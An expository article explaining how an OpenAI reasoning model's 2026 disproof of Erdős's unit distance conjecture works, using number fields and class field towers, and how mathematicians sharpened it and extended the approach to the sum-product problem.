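# How mathematicians extended OpenAI's 2026 unit distance disproof to other problems

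## What were the two Erdős conjectures, and what is a number field?

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed both the unit distance problem and the sum-product problem, which belong to combinatorics. The unit distance problem, from 1946, is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. The sum-product problem, which he first published in 1976, is whether every finite set of numbers must have either very many distinct pairwise sums or very many distinct pairwise products. Erdős conjectured an answer to each, and most specialists thought he was right. Counterexamples from algebraic number theory disproved both conjectures a week apart in May 2026, although the sum-product counterexample applies to real numbers and not to whole numbers.

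OpenAI (2026) announced the first result on 20 May. An internal general-purpose reasoning model, tested on a collection of Erdős problems, had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter, human-written version of the argument (the "digested proof" from here on) and their reactions to it. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that paper, sharpened the result to a definite exponent in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026), dated the same day.

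*The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* followed on 27 May. In it, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) say the OpenAI counterexample prompted them to return to an approach that uses number fields of large degree. On 31 May, Bloom (2026) posted *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, which explains both constructions to combinatorialists who know little algebraic number theory.

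### The unit distance problem

The function u(n) is the largest number of pairs at distance exactly 1 that n points in the plane can have. Three points can form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, so u(3) = 3. Two such triangles sharing a side give four points with five unit distances. In simple examples with large n, the number of unit distances grows in proportion to n. As OpenAI notes, points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and counting every point's neighbours counts each pair twice.

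Some longer distances in the same grid occur more often than the distance between adjacent points. Erdős chose one of these distances and shrank the whole grid until that distance became 1. In *On sets of distances of n points*, the three-page 1946 paper that opened the subject, he used this idea to get n^(1 + c/log log n) unit distances for some constant c > 0.

The important part of a statement like this is the exponent. If a count grows like n^a, multiplying n by ten multiplies the count by 10^a. Constant factors don't affect the exponent, so 2n and 100n both have exponent 1. For a million points, exponent 1 means on the order of a million pairs, and exponent 4/3 means on the order of a hundred million. The total number of pairs is about 500 billion, which corresponds to exponent 2. In Erdős's bound, the exponent exceeds 1 by c/log log n, which shrinks to 0 extremely slowly as n grows.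 Mathematicians write o(1) for any quantity that tends to 0 as n grows, so the grid gives n^(1+o(1)) pairs.

Erdős thought that no point set could do much better than the grid. In 1946 he wrote only that it "seems likely" that the number of unit distances stays below n^(1+ε), for any fixed ε > 0 once n is large. This is the same as an upper bound of n^(1+o(1)). Sawin points out that Erdős sometimes made a stronger conjecture, that n^(1 + c/log log n) was optimal. Refuting the weaker version requires a fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. A gain by a fixed power of n, however small, is called a power saving, and changing the constant c cannot produce one.

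The upper bound has come down significantly only once. Erdős's first bound was n^(3/2), up to a constant factor. It relies on the fact that two different circles of radius 1 cross in at most two points, so any two points of the set have at most two common neighbours at distance 1. Suppose each of the n points has x such neighbours. Each point then accounts for about x²/2 pairs of neighbours, so the total is about n·x²/2, and no pair is counted more than twice. There are about n²/2 pairs of points, so x is at most about √(2n), and the number of unit distances is at most a constant times n^(3/2). In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3. Several people have since found simpler proofs, but nobody had improved the exponent by the time of the OpenAI announcement. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026), released a week later,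 does not improve it either.

Before May 2026, the exponent was known only to lie between 1 and 4/3, and mathematicians commonly believed it was 1. Some evidence came from Matoušek, and later Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, who replaced ordinary distance with other notions of distance in the plane and showed that most of them, in a certain sense, obey the conjectured bound. This was a poor guide to ordinary distance, which has arithmetic structure that a typical distance lacks. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and $500 by 1995. Bloom, commenting in the paper by Alon and colleagues, thinks most human effort probably went into trying to prove the upper bound, because Erdős kept saying it was true and for decades no one found a better construction than the grid.

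### The sum-product problem

For a finite set A of numbers, A + A is the set of all sums a + b and AA is the set of all products ab, where a and b are in A and may be equal. Repeated values count once. Vertical bars denote size, so |A| is the number of elements of A.

If A is the set of whole numbers from 1 to 10, the sums are the 19 numbers from 2 to 20, and the products are the entries of the ten-by-ten multiplication table, of which 42 are distinct. If A is instead the first ten powers of 2, from 2 to 1024, there are only 19 distinct products, because multiplying two powers of 2 adds their exponents. But there are 55 distinct sums, the most that ten numbers can have.

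Longer sets of the same two kinds show the same split. With n powers of 2 the sums number n(n+1)/2, which has exponent 2, while the products number 2n − 1. The whole numbers from 1 to n have 2n − 1 sums, and their products fall short of n² by a factor smaller than any power of n. Computational Complexity's *Humans Solve Erdos Problem!!* (2026) gives Ford's exact order of growth for them, which is n² divided by (log n)^0.086 (the exponent is rounded) and by (log log n)^(3/2). A set with evenly spaced elements keeps its sums few, and a set with a constant ratio between neighbours keeps its products few. The sum-product conjecture holds that no large set can do well on both counts:

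max(|A + A|, |AA|) ≥ |A|^(2 − o(1)).

A counterexample needs arbitrarily large sets with both sizes at most |A|^(2−c), for one fixed c > 0.

The conjecture first appeared in print in Erdős's *Some recent problems and results in graph theory, combinatorics and number theory*, in the proceedings of a 1976 conference at Louisiana State University. Near the end of a long list of problems, Erdős wrote that it presumably holds for integers, real numbers and complex numbers. He added that he could not prove even the much weaker bound |A|^(1+ε) for integers. According to Bloom and colleagues, he dated the conjecture to 18 months earlier and was mainly interested in the integers.

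Most people nevertheless credit it to Erdős and Endre Szemerédi, who proved the first theorems about it. In their 1983 paper *On sums and products of integers*, they showed that some fixed c > 0 satisfies max(|A + A|, |AA|) > |A|^(1+c) for every large set of integers. They did not try to find a good value of c. They also showed that the o(1) is necessary by constructing sets of n integers for which both counts are below n² by a factor of n^(c/log log n).

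Their sets consist of numbers that are products of exactly 2j distinct small primes, for some fixed j. All these numbers lie below some bound x, so their sums lie below 2x. With a suitable choice of parameters, this allows only about n^(3/2) sums. If two of the numbers share no prime, their product has 4j distinct prime factors. Those factors can be split into two groups of 2j in a very large number of ways, and each split gives a different pair with the same product. Pairs with many primes in common are too few to matter, and the remaining pairs behave similarly, so there are far fewer distinct products than pairs.

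The correction term c/log log n also appears in Erdős's grid, and in both problems it comes from numbers with unusually many small prime factors. Erdős used such numbers to gain a little in each problem, and conjectured that no construction could gain a fixed power of n. Erdős and Szemerédi expected their upper bound to be close to the truth.

Work on the conjecture for real numbers produced a long series of lower bounds. In *On the sum-product problem*, Solymosi lists the successive values of δ for which max(|A + A|, |AA|) is at least about |A|^(1+δ):

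| Year | Author | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Nathanson | 1/31 |
| 1997 | Ford | 1/15 |
| 1998 | Elekes | 1/4 |
| 2003 | Solymosi | 3/11 |
| 2009 | Solymosi | 1/3 |

The 2009 result comes from the inequality |A + A|² · |AA| ≥ |A|^(4 − o(1)). If |A + A| and |AA| are both at most M, the left side is at most M³, so M is at least |A|^(4/3 − o(1)). Konyagin and Shkredov then raised the exponent above 4/3 by a small constant, and others enlarged the constant several times. Just before the disproof, Cushman held the record with an exponent of 4/3 + 10/4407, or about 1.3356. Bloom and colleagues observe that most of these proofs are geometric and combinatorial and use no number theory, which is why they work for any finite set of real numbers. The record exponent was far below the conjectured 2, so the lower bounds gave no strong reason to think that 2 was correct.

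### The grid as a set of Gaussian integers

Rewriting Erdős's grid with complex numbers shows how number theory enters the unit distance problem. The grid point (a, b) becomes the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. Gaussian integers have their own primes and, like ordinary whole numbers, factor into them in essentially one way. The squared distance from a + bi to the origin is a² + b², which equals (a + bi)(a − bi), the number times its complex conjugate.

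Consider 65 = 5 × 13. Both factors are prime among the whole numbers, but among the Gaussian integers each breaks into a conjugate pair:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives four possible products, 4 + 7i, 8 − i, 8 + i and 4 − 7i. Each product times its conjugate is 65, because together they contain all four factors. Multiplying a product by 1, −1, i or −i only rotates it about the origin by a multiple of a quarter turn. This gives 16 grid points, all on the circle of radius √65 around the origin: (±4, ±7), (±7, ±4), (±8, ±1) and (±1, ±8).

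The grid looks the same from every point, so in a large grid of n points, each point away from the edges has 16 others at distance √65. Dividing all coordinates by √65 turns these into about 8n unit distances, compared with about 2n when only adjacent points are one unit apart. Since 17 factors as (4 + i)(4 − i), multiplying 65 by 17 doubles the number of choices. This gives 32 points on a circle of squared radius 1105, and about 16n unit distances after rescaling.

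Every further prime of this type doubles the count again. The primes that break into a conjugate pair are exactly those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, and there are infinitely many. But the circle grows with every prime and has to fit inside a grid of side √n, so the product m of the chosen primes can be at most about n. Using the k smallest suitable primes gives 4 × 2^k points on the circle. The product of these primes grows roughly like k^k, so k can be about log n/log log n (with natural logarithms), and 2^k is then about n^(0.69/log log n). The double logarithm in Erdős's bound comes from this calculation. The excess in the exponent is about 0.13 when n is 10^100 and still about 0.09 when n is 10^1000, but it goes to 0 because each doubling requires a larger prime than the last.

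In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers remarks that treating the grid as the Gaussian integers gives an algebraic structure that one can try to generalise. This would mean looking for another number system in which more small primes break up into factors. The 2026 counterexamples use such systems, and the terms below describe them.

### Number fields

A **number field** extends the rational numbers by a root of a polynomial with rational coefficients. Adding i, a root of x² + 1, gives the field Q(i), which consists of all numbers a + bi with a and b rational. Adding √2 gives Q(√2), which consists of all numbers a + b√2. The **degree** of a number field is its dimension over the rationals, meaning the number of rational coordinates needed to specify an element. Q(i) and Q(√2) both have degree 2. Adding the cube root of 2 gives a field of degree 3, because the square of that root needs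 its own coordinate.

The **ring of integers** of a number field plays the role that the whole numbers play in the rationals. It consists of the elements that are roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. In Q(i) these are the Gaussian integers, and in Q(√2) they are the numbers a + b√2 with a and b whole. Some elements may look like fractions. For example, the golden ratio (1 + √5)/2 belongs to the ring of integers of Q(√5) because it is a root of x² − x − 1.

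An **embedding** is a way of placing the field inside the real or complex numbers that preserves addition and multiplication. Q(√2) has two embeddings because √2 and −√2 both square to 2, so √2 can be sent to either one. One embedding sends a + b√2 to itself and the other to a − b√2. A field of degree d has d embeddings. If they all map into the real numbers, the field is **totally real**, as Q(√2) is. A **CM field** is a totally real field enlarged by the square root of an element that is negative in every embedding. Q(i) is the simplest example, since it enlarges the rationals by the square root of −1, and adding i to Q(√2) gives a CM field of degree 4. In Sawin's account, Erdős's grid is the case where the CM field is Q(i) and the totally real field below it is the rationals.

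A **lattice** is a regularly repeating arrangement of points in space, such as the square grid. The Gaussian integers form one. The integers of Q(√2) do not form one on the real line, because they crowd together there. For example, √2 − 1 is about 0.41, and its powers get arbitrarily close to 0. Mathematicians instead use both embeddings as coordinates, plotting a + b√2 at the point (a + b√2, a − b√2) in the plane. When the first coordinate is tiny, the second has to be large, since their product a² − 2b² is a nonzero whole number (except at the origin). This keeps the plotted points from coming too close together, and they form a lattice in the plane. In the same way, a totally real field of degree d gives a lattice in d-dimensional space.

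The **discriminant** measures how sparse that lattice is. For a totally real field, the square root of the discriminant is the volume of the lattice's repeating cell. Q(√2) has discriminant 8, so its cell has area √8, about 2.83. Q(√5) has discriminant 5, so its lattice is denser. The **root discriminant** of a field of degree d is the absolute value of its discriminant to the power 1/d, which allows comparison between fields of different degrees. Both counterexamples need fields of ever larger degree whose root discriminants stay below a fixed bound, because otherwise the lattices would become too sparse to supply enough points.

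A **unit** is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field. The Gaussian integers have four units, 1, −1, i and −i, which produced the rotations above. Q(√2) has infinitely many, because 1 + √2 is a unit (its reciprocal is √2 − 1) and so are all its powers. The product of two units is a unit, and multiplying units adds their logarithms, so plotting the logarithms of each unit's absolute values in the various embeddings gives a second lattice. For Q(√2) this lattice is a row of evenly spaced points on a line. The **regulator** measures how sparse the lattice is, and for Q(√2) it equals log(1 + √2), about 0.88. The unit distance construction makes little use of this second lattice, but the sum-product counterexample depends on it.

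Unique factorisation, which made the count for 65 simple, fails in many number fields. In Q(√−5), the number 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks up further. Number theorists restore unique factorisation with **ideals**. An ideal is a collection of integers of the field that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any integer of the field. The multiples of a single number form an ideal, but some ideals are not of this form, and these supply the missing factors. The **class number** counts the types of ideal, where two ideals have the same type if multiplying one by an element of the field gives the other. It is 1 for the Gaussian integers, where every ideal consists of the multiples of a single number, and 2 for Q(√−5).

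The class number affects how many lattice points lie on a circle. In Q(√−5), the squared distance of a + b√−5 from the origin is a² + 5b², and the primes 3, 7 and 29 each factor into a conjugate pair of prime ideals. For 21 = 3 × 7, there are four ways to choose one ideal from each pair, and each choice gives a product generated by a single number. These numbers are 4 ± √−5 and 1 ± 2√−5, and with their negatives they give eight lattice points on the circle of squared radius 21. For 87 = 3 × 29, there are also four choices, but none gives a product generated by a single number, so the circle of squared radius 87 has no lattice points. A large class number can therefore cancel the gain from having many choices, so any attempt to generalise the grid has to limit the class number.

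In a field of degree n, a **split prime** is an ordinary prime that factors into n distinct prime ideals, the most possible. Q(i) has degree 2, and the primes 5, 13 and 17 each split into two prime ideals there. The primes 2 and 3 do not split, because 3 stays prime and 2 is a unit times the square of 1 + i, which gives only one distinct prime ideal.

| Field | Integers | Discriminant | Units | Class number | First split primes |
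|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(i) | a + bi | −4 | four | 1 | 5, 13, 17 |
| Q(√2) | a + b√2 | 8 | infinitely many | 1 | 7, 17, 23 |
| Q(√−5) | a + b√−5 | −20 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 3, 7, 23 |

In Q(i), a split prime gives one conjugate pair, which doubles the number of points on the circle. In a CM field of degree d, a single small prime that splits completely gives d/2 such pairs.

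## How did the OpenAI proof beat the square grid?

The prime 17 shows what a larger field can add. Among the Gaussian integers it factors as (1 + 4i)(1 − 4i), which is one conjugate pair and so two choices. The field Q(i, √2), which has degree 4, contains those two numbers and also 3 + 2√2i and 3 − 2√2i, whose product is 9 + 8 = 17. Unique factorisation still holds there, because all four numbers break up further. In this field 17 is a product of four primes in two conjugate pairs, and choosing one prime from each pair gives these four numbers, up to unit factors. Dividing a number by its conjugate then gives a number of absolute value 1, for example:

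(1 + 4i)/(1 − 4i) = (−15 + 8i)/17 and (3 + 2√2i)/(3 − 2√2i) = (1 + 12√2i)/17.

Each such number is a direction for the unit distance problem, because adding it to a point in the plane gives another point at distance 1 from the first.

In a CM field of degree 2f where 17 splits completely, 17 alone gives 2^f choices. Larger fields also have drawbacks, because their lattices have more dimensions and therefore more points, and their class numbers may be large. The OpenAI proof uses a sequence of fields in which the number of choices grows fast enough to outweigh these drawbacks. The steps below follow the digested proof by Alon and colleagues.

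### From a lattice to points in the plane

A point set has many unit distances if there are many directions in which moving by distance 1 takes most of its points to other points of the set. A simple but inefficient way to achieve this is to take d unit vectors with no special relation between them and form the 2^d sums of all their subsets. Adding or removing one vector moves a sum by distance 1, so each of the n = 2^d points has d neighbours at distance 1, and the total is about ½ n log₂ n. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an edited summary of the model's reasoning, explains that this example is inefficient because every new direction adds a dimension and doubles the number of points. Erdős's grid does better because all its directions lie in a single two-dimensional lattice. The new proof lets the dimension grow, but the number of directions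 grows exponentially with it.

The embeddings of a CM field K of degree 2f come in f conjugate pairs. With one embedding from each pair as a coordinate, the integers of K form a lattice in C^f, the space of lists of f complex numbers. Let U be the set of lattice vectors whose f coordinates all have absolute value 1. The proof takes the lattice points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R and keeps only the first coordinate of each. These complex numbers form a set of points in the plane.

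No two lattice points land on the same point of the plane, because an embedding sends only 0 to 0. If x lies in the smaller window of radius R − 1 and u belongs to U, then x + u lies in the window of radius R, and the first coordinates of x and x + u are at distance 1. Every point of the smaller window therefore has |U| neighbours. This counts each pair at most twice, so the number of unit distances is at least half of |U| times the number of points in the smaller window.

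The window has to restrict every coordinate. When the degree of K exceeds 2, the first coordinates of the lattice points are dense in the plane, so restricting only the first coordinate to a disc would leave infinitely many points. The vectors in U also need length 1 in every coordinate, not just the first, because a vector with a very long second coordinate would carry every point out of the window.

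In high dimensions, most of the window's volume lies near its edge. The smaller window occupies a fraction ((R − 1)/R)^(2f) of the volume, which is only 1/4^f when R = 2. A fixed number of directions cannot make up for this loss as f grows, so |U| has to grow like u^f for a sufficiently large constant u.

To find how large, Alon and colleagues estimate the number of points from both sides. Sliding the lattice around, the average number of points in a window equals the window's volume divided by the volume of the lattice's repeating cell, so in some position the smaller window contains at least that many. For the upper bound, suppose any two lattice points differ by at least δ in some coordinate. Then products of discs of radius δ/2 around the points do not overlap, which limits how many fit. With R = 2, the estimates are

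number of points ≤ N^f, where N = 36/δ²,

2 × (number of unit distances) ≥ (N × πu/(36v))^f.

Here v measures how badly the lattice is stretched: v^f is the volume of the cell divided by δ^(2f). If u is greater than 36v/π, and u, v and δ keep the same values while f goes to infinity, then the exponent of the number of unit distances exceeds 1 by at least

log(πu/(36v)) / log(36/δ²).

This quantity does not depend on f, so it is a power saving. A very small δ makes it small but not zero. The argument therefore still works with a fine lattice that has a huge number of points, as long as the fineness is the same for every field.

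### Producing the directions

In a CM field, every embedding sends the conjugate ᾱ of an element α to the complex conjugate of α's image. So if α is nonzero, the ratio α/ᾱ has absolute value 1 in all f coordinates.

Suppose an ordinary prime p splits completely in K, giving f conjugate pairs of prime ideals P₁, P̄₁ up to P_f, P̄_f. Fix a whole number k, and for each pair choose an exponent a_j between 0 and k. Multiplying P_j^(a_j) · P̄_j^(k − a_j) over all pairs gives an ideal, and the different choices of exponents give (k + 1)^f ideals. When k = 1, this means choosing one prime ideal from each pair, as with 17 above.

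If each of these ideals consisted of the multiples of a single number w, then w/w̄ would be the desired direction. In general many do not, so the proof uses the pigeonhole principle. The field has h types of ideal, where h is its class number, so some type includes at least (k + 1)^f/h of the ideals. The proof keeps only those, picks one, and divides the others by it. Each quotient comes from a single number α, possibly a fraction, because the two ideals are of the same type, and α/ᾱ is a direction. This also works for the failed case of 87 in Q(√−5). Its four ideals are all of the same type, and one of their quotients comes from (2 + √−5)/3, which has absolute value 1.

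Different ideals give different directions. If the fixed ideal has exponents b_j, then P_j occurs in α/ᾱ with exponent 2(a_j − b_j), so the factorisation of the direction determines the ideal that produced it. The exponents also show that multiplying any direction by p^(2k) gives an integer of K, so all the directions lie in the lattice formed by dividing the integers of K by p^(2k). A nonzero integer of K has absolute value at least 1 in some embedding, so this finer lattice has δ = p^(−2k).

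Raising k in a single small field adds few directions relative to the number of points. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning gives the example of the Gaussian integers and the prime 5. Among Gaussian integers divided by 5^m, only 4(2m + 1) have absolute value 1, while the number of points in a fixed window grows like 25^m. The number of directions therefore grows only like the logarithm of the number of points. If f grows while k stays fixed, both counts are powers with exponent f, so the number of directions is a fixed power of the number of points.

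### Keeping the costs bounded

The class number is at most the absolute value of the discriminant once the degree reaches 4. If r is an upper bound for the root discriminant, then h is at most r^(2f), and at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f directions survive the pigeonhole step. The stretching constant v can be taken as r/2. The requirement that u exceed 36v/π then becomes

k + 1 > 18r³/π.

The right side depends on the fields but not on k, so any sufficiently large k satisfies the inequality. This reduces the geometric problem to the number theory question of whether there is an infinite sequence of CM fields, with degrees going to infinity and root discriminants below a fixed bound, in which one fixed prime splits completely.

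Most easy ways to raise the degree also raise the root discriminant. For example, adjoining the square roots of more and more primes makes each new prime divide the discriminant. A prime divides the discriminant when it **ramifies**, meaning that some prime ideal occurs more than once in its factorisation, as the ideal generated by 1 + i does in the factorisation of 2 in the Gaussian integers. Alon and colleagues therefore fix a finite set T of odd primes and consider totally real fields in which only primes in T ramify. The degrees of these fields are powers of 2, and each prime p in T contributes a factor of at most p to the root discriminant. The root discriminant is therefore at most the product of the primes in T, whatever the degree. Adjoining i to such a field gives a CM field and at most doubles this bound.

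The remaining step is to show that there are infinitely many of these fields. An infinite chain of them, each containing the previous one, is called a **class field tower**.

### The Golod-Shafarevich criterion

The symmetries of a number field, meaning the rearrangements that preserve addition and multiplication, form its **Galois group**. In Q(√5, √13), one symmetry changes the sign of √5 and another changes the sign of √13. Every symmetry is a combination of these two, so they are called generators. They satisfy three relations: doing the first twice has no effect, doing the second twice has no effect, and their order does not matter. The group has four elements, the same as the degree of the field.

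For fields of this kind, the size of the symmetry group equals the degree. The symmetries of all the fields allowed by T together form a single group G, and if G is infinite, the degrees have no upper limit. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved a criterion that can show G is infinite without constructing the fields. If a finite group's size is a power of a prime and it needs d generators, describing it takes more than d²/4 relations. A group of the relevant type with d generators and at most d²/4 relations must therefore be infinite.

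A rough count shows where the number d²/4 comes from. Let c_m be the number of words of length m in the generators that remain independent once the relations have been imposed. Each word of length m − 1 can be extended in d ways. Each relation acts on words of length at least 2, so it cancels at most one extension for every word of length m − 2. This gives

c_m ≥ d·c_(m−1) − r·c_(m−2),

where r is now the number of relations. With five generators and six relations, the lower bounds begin 1, 5, 19, 65, 211 and keep growing. With seven relations they begin 1, 5, 18, 55, 149, but they turn negative at length 9 and no longer guarantee anything. In general, if r is at most d²/4, each c_m is at least d/2 times the one before, so for d of 2 or more the words never run out. The full proof carries out a version of this count in an algebra built from the group.

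The chosen prime p must also split completely in every field of the tower. Each prime outside T determines a symmetry called its Frobenius element (strictly, a family of closely related symmetries), which is trivial exactly when the prime splits completely. Requiring the Frobenius element of p to be trivial restricts the tower to fields where p splits completely, and adds only one relation. A new relation could also remove a generator, but this one does not if p already splits completely in the fields obtained by adjoining only square roots, since those fields account for all the generators.

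### A tower with six ramified primes

Alon and colleagues take T = {3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17} and p = 101. Each generator corresponds to an independent square root that can be adjoined without making any prime outside T ramify. The roots √5, √13 and √17 qualify. Adjoining √3, √7 or √11 would make 2 ramify, because 3, 7 and 11 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, but the products √21 and √33 are allowed. The root √77 is not independent of these two, since 21 × 33 = 9 × 77. This leaves five generators, and by a theorem of Shafarevich the tower has at most five relations before 101 is taken into account.

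The prime 101 splits completely in the field with these five square roots because 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 are all squares modulo 101. They are the remainders when 45², 35², 44², 18² and 29², respectively, are divided by 101. Also, 10² = 100 is −1 modulo 101, so 101 still splits completely when i is adjoined. The condition on 101 adds a sixth relation. Since 6 is at most 5²/4 = 6.25, the group is infinite and the tower never ends.

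With this choice, a second split prime would raise the bound on the number of relations to seven, and the criterion would no longer apply. Larger sets T allow many more split primes, because d²/4 grows quadratically while each split prime adds only one relation. Ten ramified primes of the same mixed kind give nine generators, and since 9²/4 = 20.25, the criterion allows eleven split primes.

The root discriminants stay below r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510. The smallest k that satisfies the requirement is about 7.6 × 10^17. The actual counts are the resulting numbers in the following table raised to the power f.

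| Quantity per unit of f | Formula | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of exponent | k + 1 | 7.6 × 10^17 |
| Largest possible loss to the class number | r² | 2.6 × 10^11 |
| Directions that remain | (k + 1)/r² | 2.9 × 10^6 |
| Directions required | 18r/π | 2.9 × 10^6 |

The remaining directions exceed the requirement by a factor of about 1 + 10^-18. Dividing the logarithm of this factor by log(36/δ²), which is about 1.4 × 10^19, gives the amount by which the final exponent exceeds 1, which is 6.24 × 10^-38. The point sets are enormous because their size involves raising 36/δ², a number with about 6 × 10^18 digits, to the power f.

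The excess is so small largely because k is the first value that works. With a k about 2.7 times larger, the same formula gives an excess of about 2.6 × 10^-20, more than 10^17 times as large. Alon and colleagues wanted a short proof and did not try to get a good exponent. Sawin later tried to improve the exponent and reached 1.014.

### Fixed primes and growing fields

*A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, simplifies the comparison with Erdős's grid by ignoring the class number and the other constant factors. It takes a field of degree D and t split primes, all of size about T (here a number, not the set of ramified primes). The primes give about Dt/2 conjugate pairs and therefore about 2^(Dt/2) directions. The window contains n ≈ T^(Dt/2) points, so there are about n^(1 + log 2/log T) unit distances.

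The degree D has cancelled from the exponent, which depends only on the size of the primes. But n has to go to infinity, so either t or D must grow. Erdős keeps D = 2 and uses more and more primes, so T grows and the gain log 2/log T shrinks to 0. The OpenAI proof keeps the same primes and lets D grow, so the gain stays the same while n goes to infinity. The bounded root discriminants and large k handle the constant factors that this estimate leaves out.

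Alon and colleagues also express the difference in terms of sums of two squares. In a fixed totally real field, the number of ways to write 4D² as x² + y², with D now an ordinary whole number and x and y integers of the field, grows more slowly than any fixed power of D. Along the tower, however, one can choose a D for which the number of ways grows exponentially with the degree. In the same paper, Arul Shankar separates two changes from Erdős's method: varying the field and letting its degree grow. Number theorists who study statistics of number fields often fix a prime and vary the field, but usually within a family of fixed degree, and letting the degree grow as well is much less common.

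Sawin explains in his comments on the proof why replacing Q(i) with a single better field would not have been enough. For any fixed CM field K with totally real subfield F, the construction can use all the prime ideals of F that split in K and have norm below X, where the norm of a prime ideal is the number of remainders modulo that ideal. Each such ideal doubles the number of directions and multiplies the number of points by its norm. In every number field, the number of prime ideals with norm below X is asymptotically X/log X, and about half of those in F split in K. This gives about 2^(X/(2 log X)) directions and e^(X/2) points. With n = e^(X/2) points, there are about n^(log 2/log log n) directions, which is what Erdős obtained from the Gaussian integers.

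A field where 101 splits completely starts with an advantage, because it has many prime ideals of norm 101. But in a fixed field this advantage is finite, and as X grows the density of prime ideals approaches that of the ordinary primes. Sawin considers whether the smaller correction terms might favour some fields. For large X, the main corrections help at some values of X and hurt at others, and they outweigh the effect of the class number. Experiments with larger windows in fields of degree 4, 6 or 8 would therefore have shown no improvement with the degree, and no reason to try a sequence of fields. The new proof keeps the window bounded and changes the field instead.

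### The model's own version

OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* (2026) prints the model's answer word for word, over about three pages, followed by a longer exposition that people edited. An AI wrote the prompt, and the task was to prove or disprove the stronger form of the conjecture, with upper bound n^(1 + C/log log n). The model's construction beat the square grid by a fixed power of n, which refuted the weaker form as well. An automated grading system rated the answer very likely correct before any mathematician examined it closely.

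The model's proof has the same outline as the digested one, but it uses a different tower and a different way of making the choices outgrow the losses. It starts with ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 3 and uses them to build a totally real field F of degree 3. It then considers unramified extensions of F whose degrees are powers of 3, so the root discriminant stays constant along the tower. The tower's Galois group has d ≥ ℓ − 1 generators and at most d + C relations, where C is a constant.

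The model uses t = d²/100 split primes, rounded down, each with k = 1, instead of high powers of one prime. Each of these primes has three prime ideals in F, so the splitting conditions add 3t relations. The total is about d + 3d²/100, which is below d²/4 for large d, so the Golod-Shafarevich criterion applies.

Using more split primes requires more ramified primes, which raise the root discriminant and therefore the bound on the class number. Per unit of f (here the degree of the totally real field), the split primes contribute a factor of 2^t, where t grows like ℓ², while the logarithm of the class number bound grows only like ℓ log ℓ. For sufficiently large ℓ, the factor from the split primes therefore exceeds the class number bound, and ℓ then stays fixed while the tower grows. The model also makes the window large enough that the loss at its edge is less than half of the gain. It did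 not compute the resulting exponent, which Sawin expects would be very small.

After reading this proof, Sawin suggested taking all the prime ideals above a single ordinary prime and raising them to high powers. The proof then no longer has to balance ramified primes against split primes, since k can grow without changing the tower. Alon and colleagues describe the model's argument as "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, because an earlier theorem of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna already supplied towers with infinitely many split primes.

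Victor Wang suggested replacing the 3-towers with 2-towers. The stated reason for using 3 in the model's proof was to avoid complications with the prime 2 and with real embeddings. A field in a 3-tower stays totally real automatically, because a real embedding that became complex would produce a symmetry of order 2, which a group whose size is a power of 3 cannot have. A 2-tower needs total realness as a separate condition, but its base can be the rational numbers and its generators are ordinary square roots, so the example with 101 can be checked by hand.

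The theorem also disproved a related conjecture that Erdős and Peter Fishburn published in 1997. They considered sets of n points in which every point has at least k others at the same distance from it, where the distance may vary from point to point, and predicted that k must be smaller than any fixed power of n. In the new sets, the average number of neighbours at distance 1 is at least a fixed power of n. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* uses the standard fact that any graph with average degree at least 2k contains a subgraph in which every point has at least k neighbours. Restricting the new sets to such subgraphs gives counterexamples in which the distance is 1 for every point.

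## How did Will Sawin reach the exponent 1.014, and where does it stand now?

Sawin proved that for arbitrarily large n there are sets of n points with more than n^1.014 unit distances, and his calculation gives an exponent of 1.014114. The exponent's excess over 1 is more than 10^35 times the 6.24 × 10^-38 in the digested proof, and about one twenty-fourth of the 1/3 allowed by the upper bound n^(4/3). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports Sawin's description of the gain as roughly one percent more pairs per doubling of the number of points. This matches the exponent, because doubling n multiplies the average number of neighbours at distance 1 by 2^0.0141, or about 1.0098.

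Sawin knew the proof before it was public, though some accounts have him following days after OpenAI. OpenAI privately contacted him, Litt, Gowers and other mathematicians to verify it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. He co-wrote the digested version of the proof, and OpenAI's 20 May announcement, *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, already cites his forthcoming value of 0.014. In his own paper, dated the same day, Sawin went back through the argument looking for inefficiencies.

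### A coarser lattice with as many directions

As before, K is a CM field of degree 2f, and F is the totally real field of degree f inside it. The digested proof estimates the number of points and the number of unit distances separately, so the volume of the lattice's repeating cell weakens its bound. Sawin estimates their ratio instead. If a window of radius R is placed on the lattice at random, the expected numbers of points and unit distances are both inversely proportional to the cell volume, so the volume cancels in the ratio. If the lattice contains M directions, some position of the window gives an average of at least M(1 − 1/R)^(2f) neighbours per point. Sawin also takes R = 72 instead of the digested proof's R = 2, which changes the factor lost at the edge from 1/4^f to about 0.97^f.

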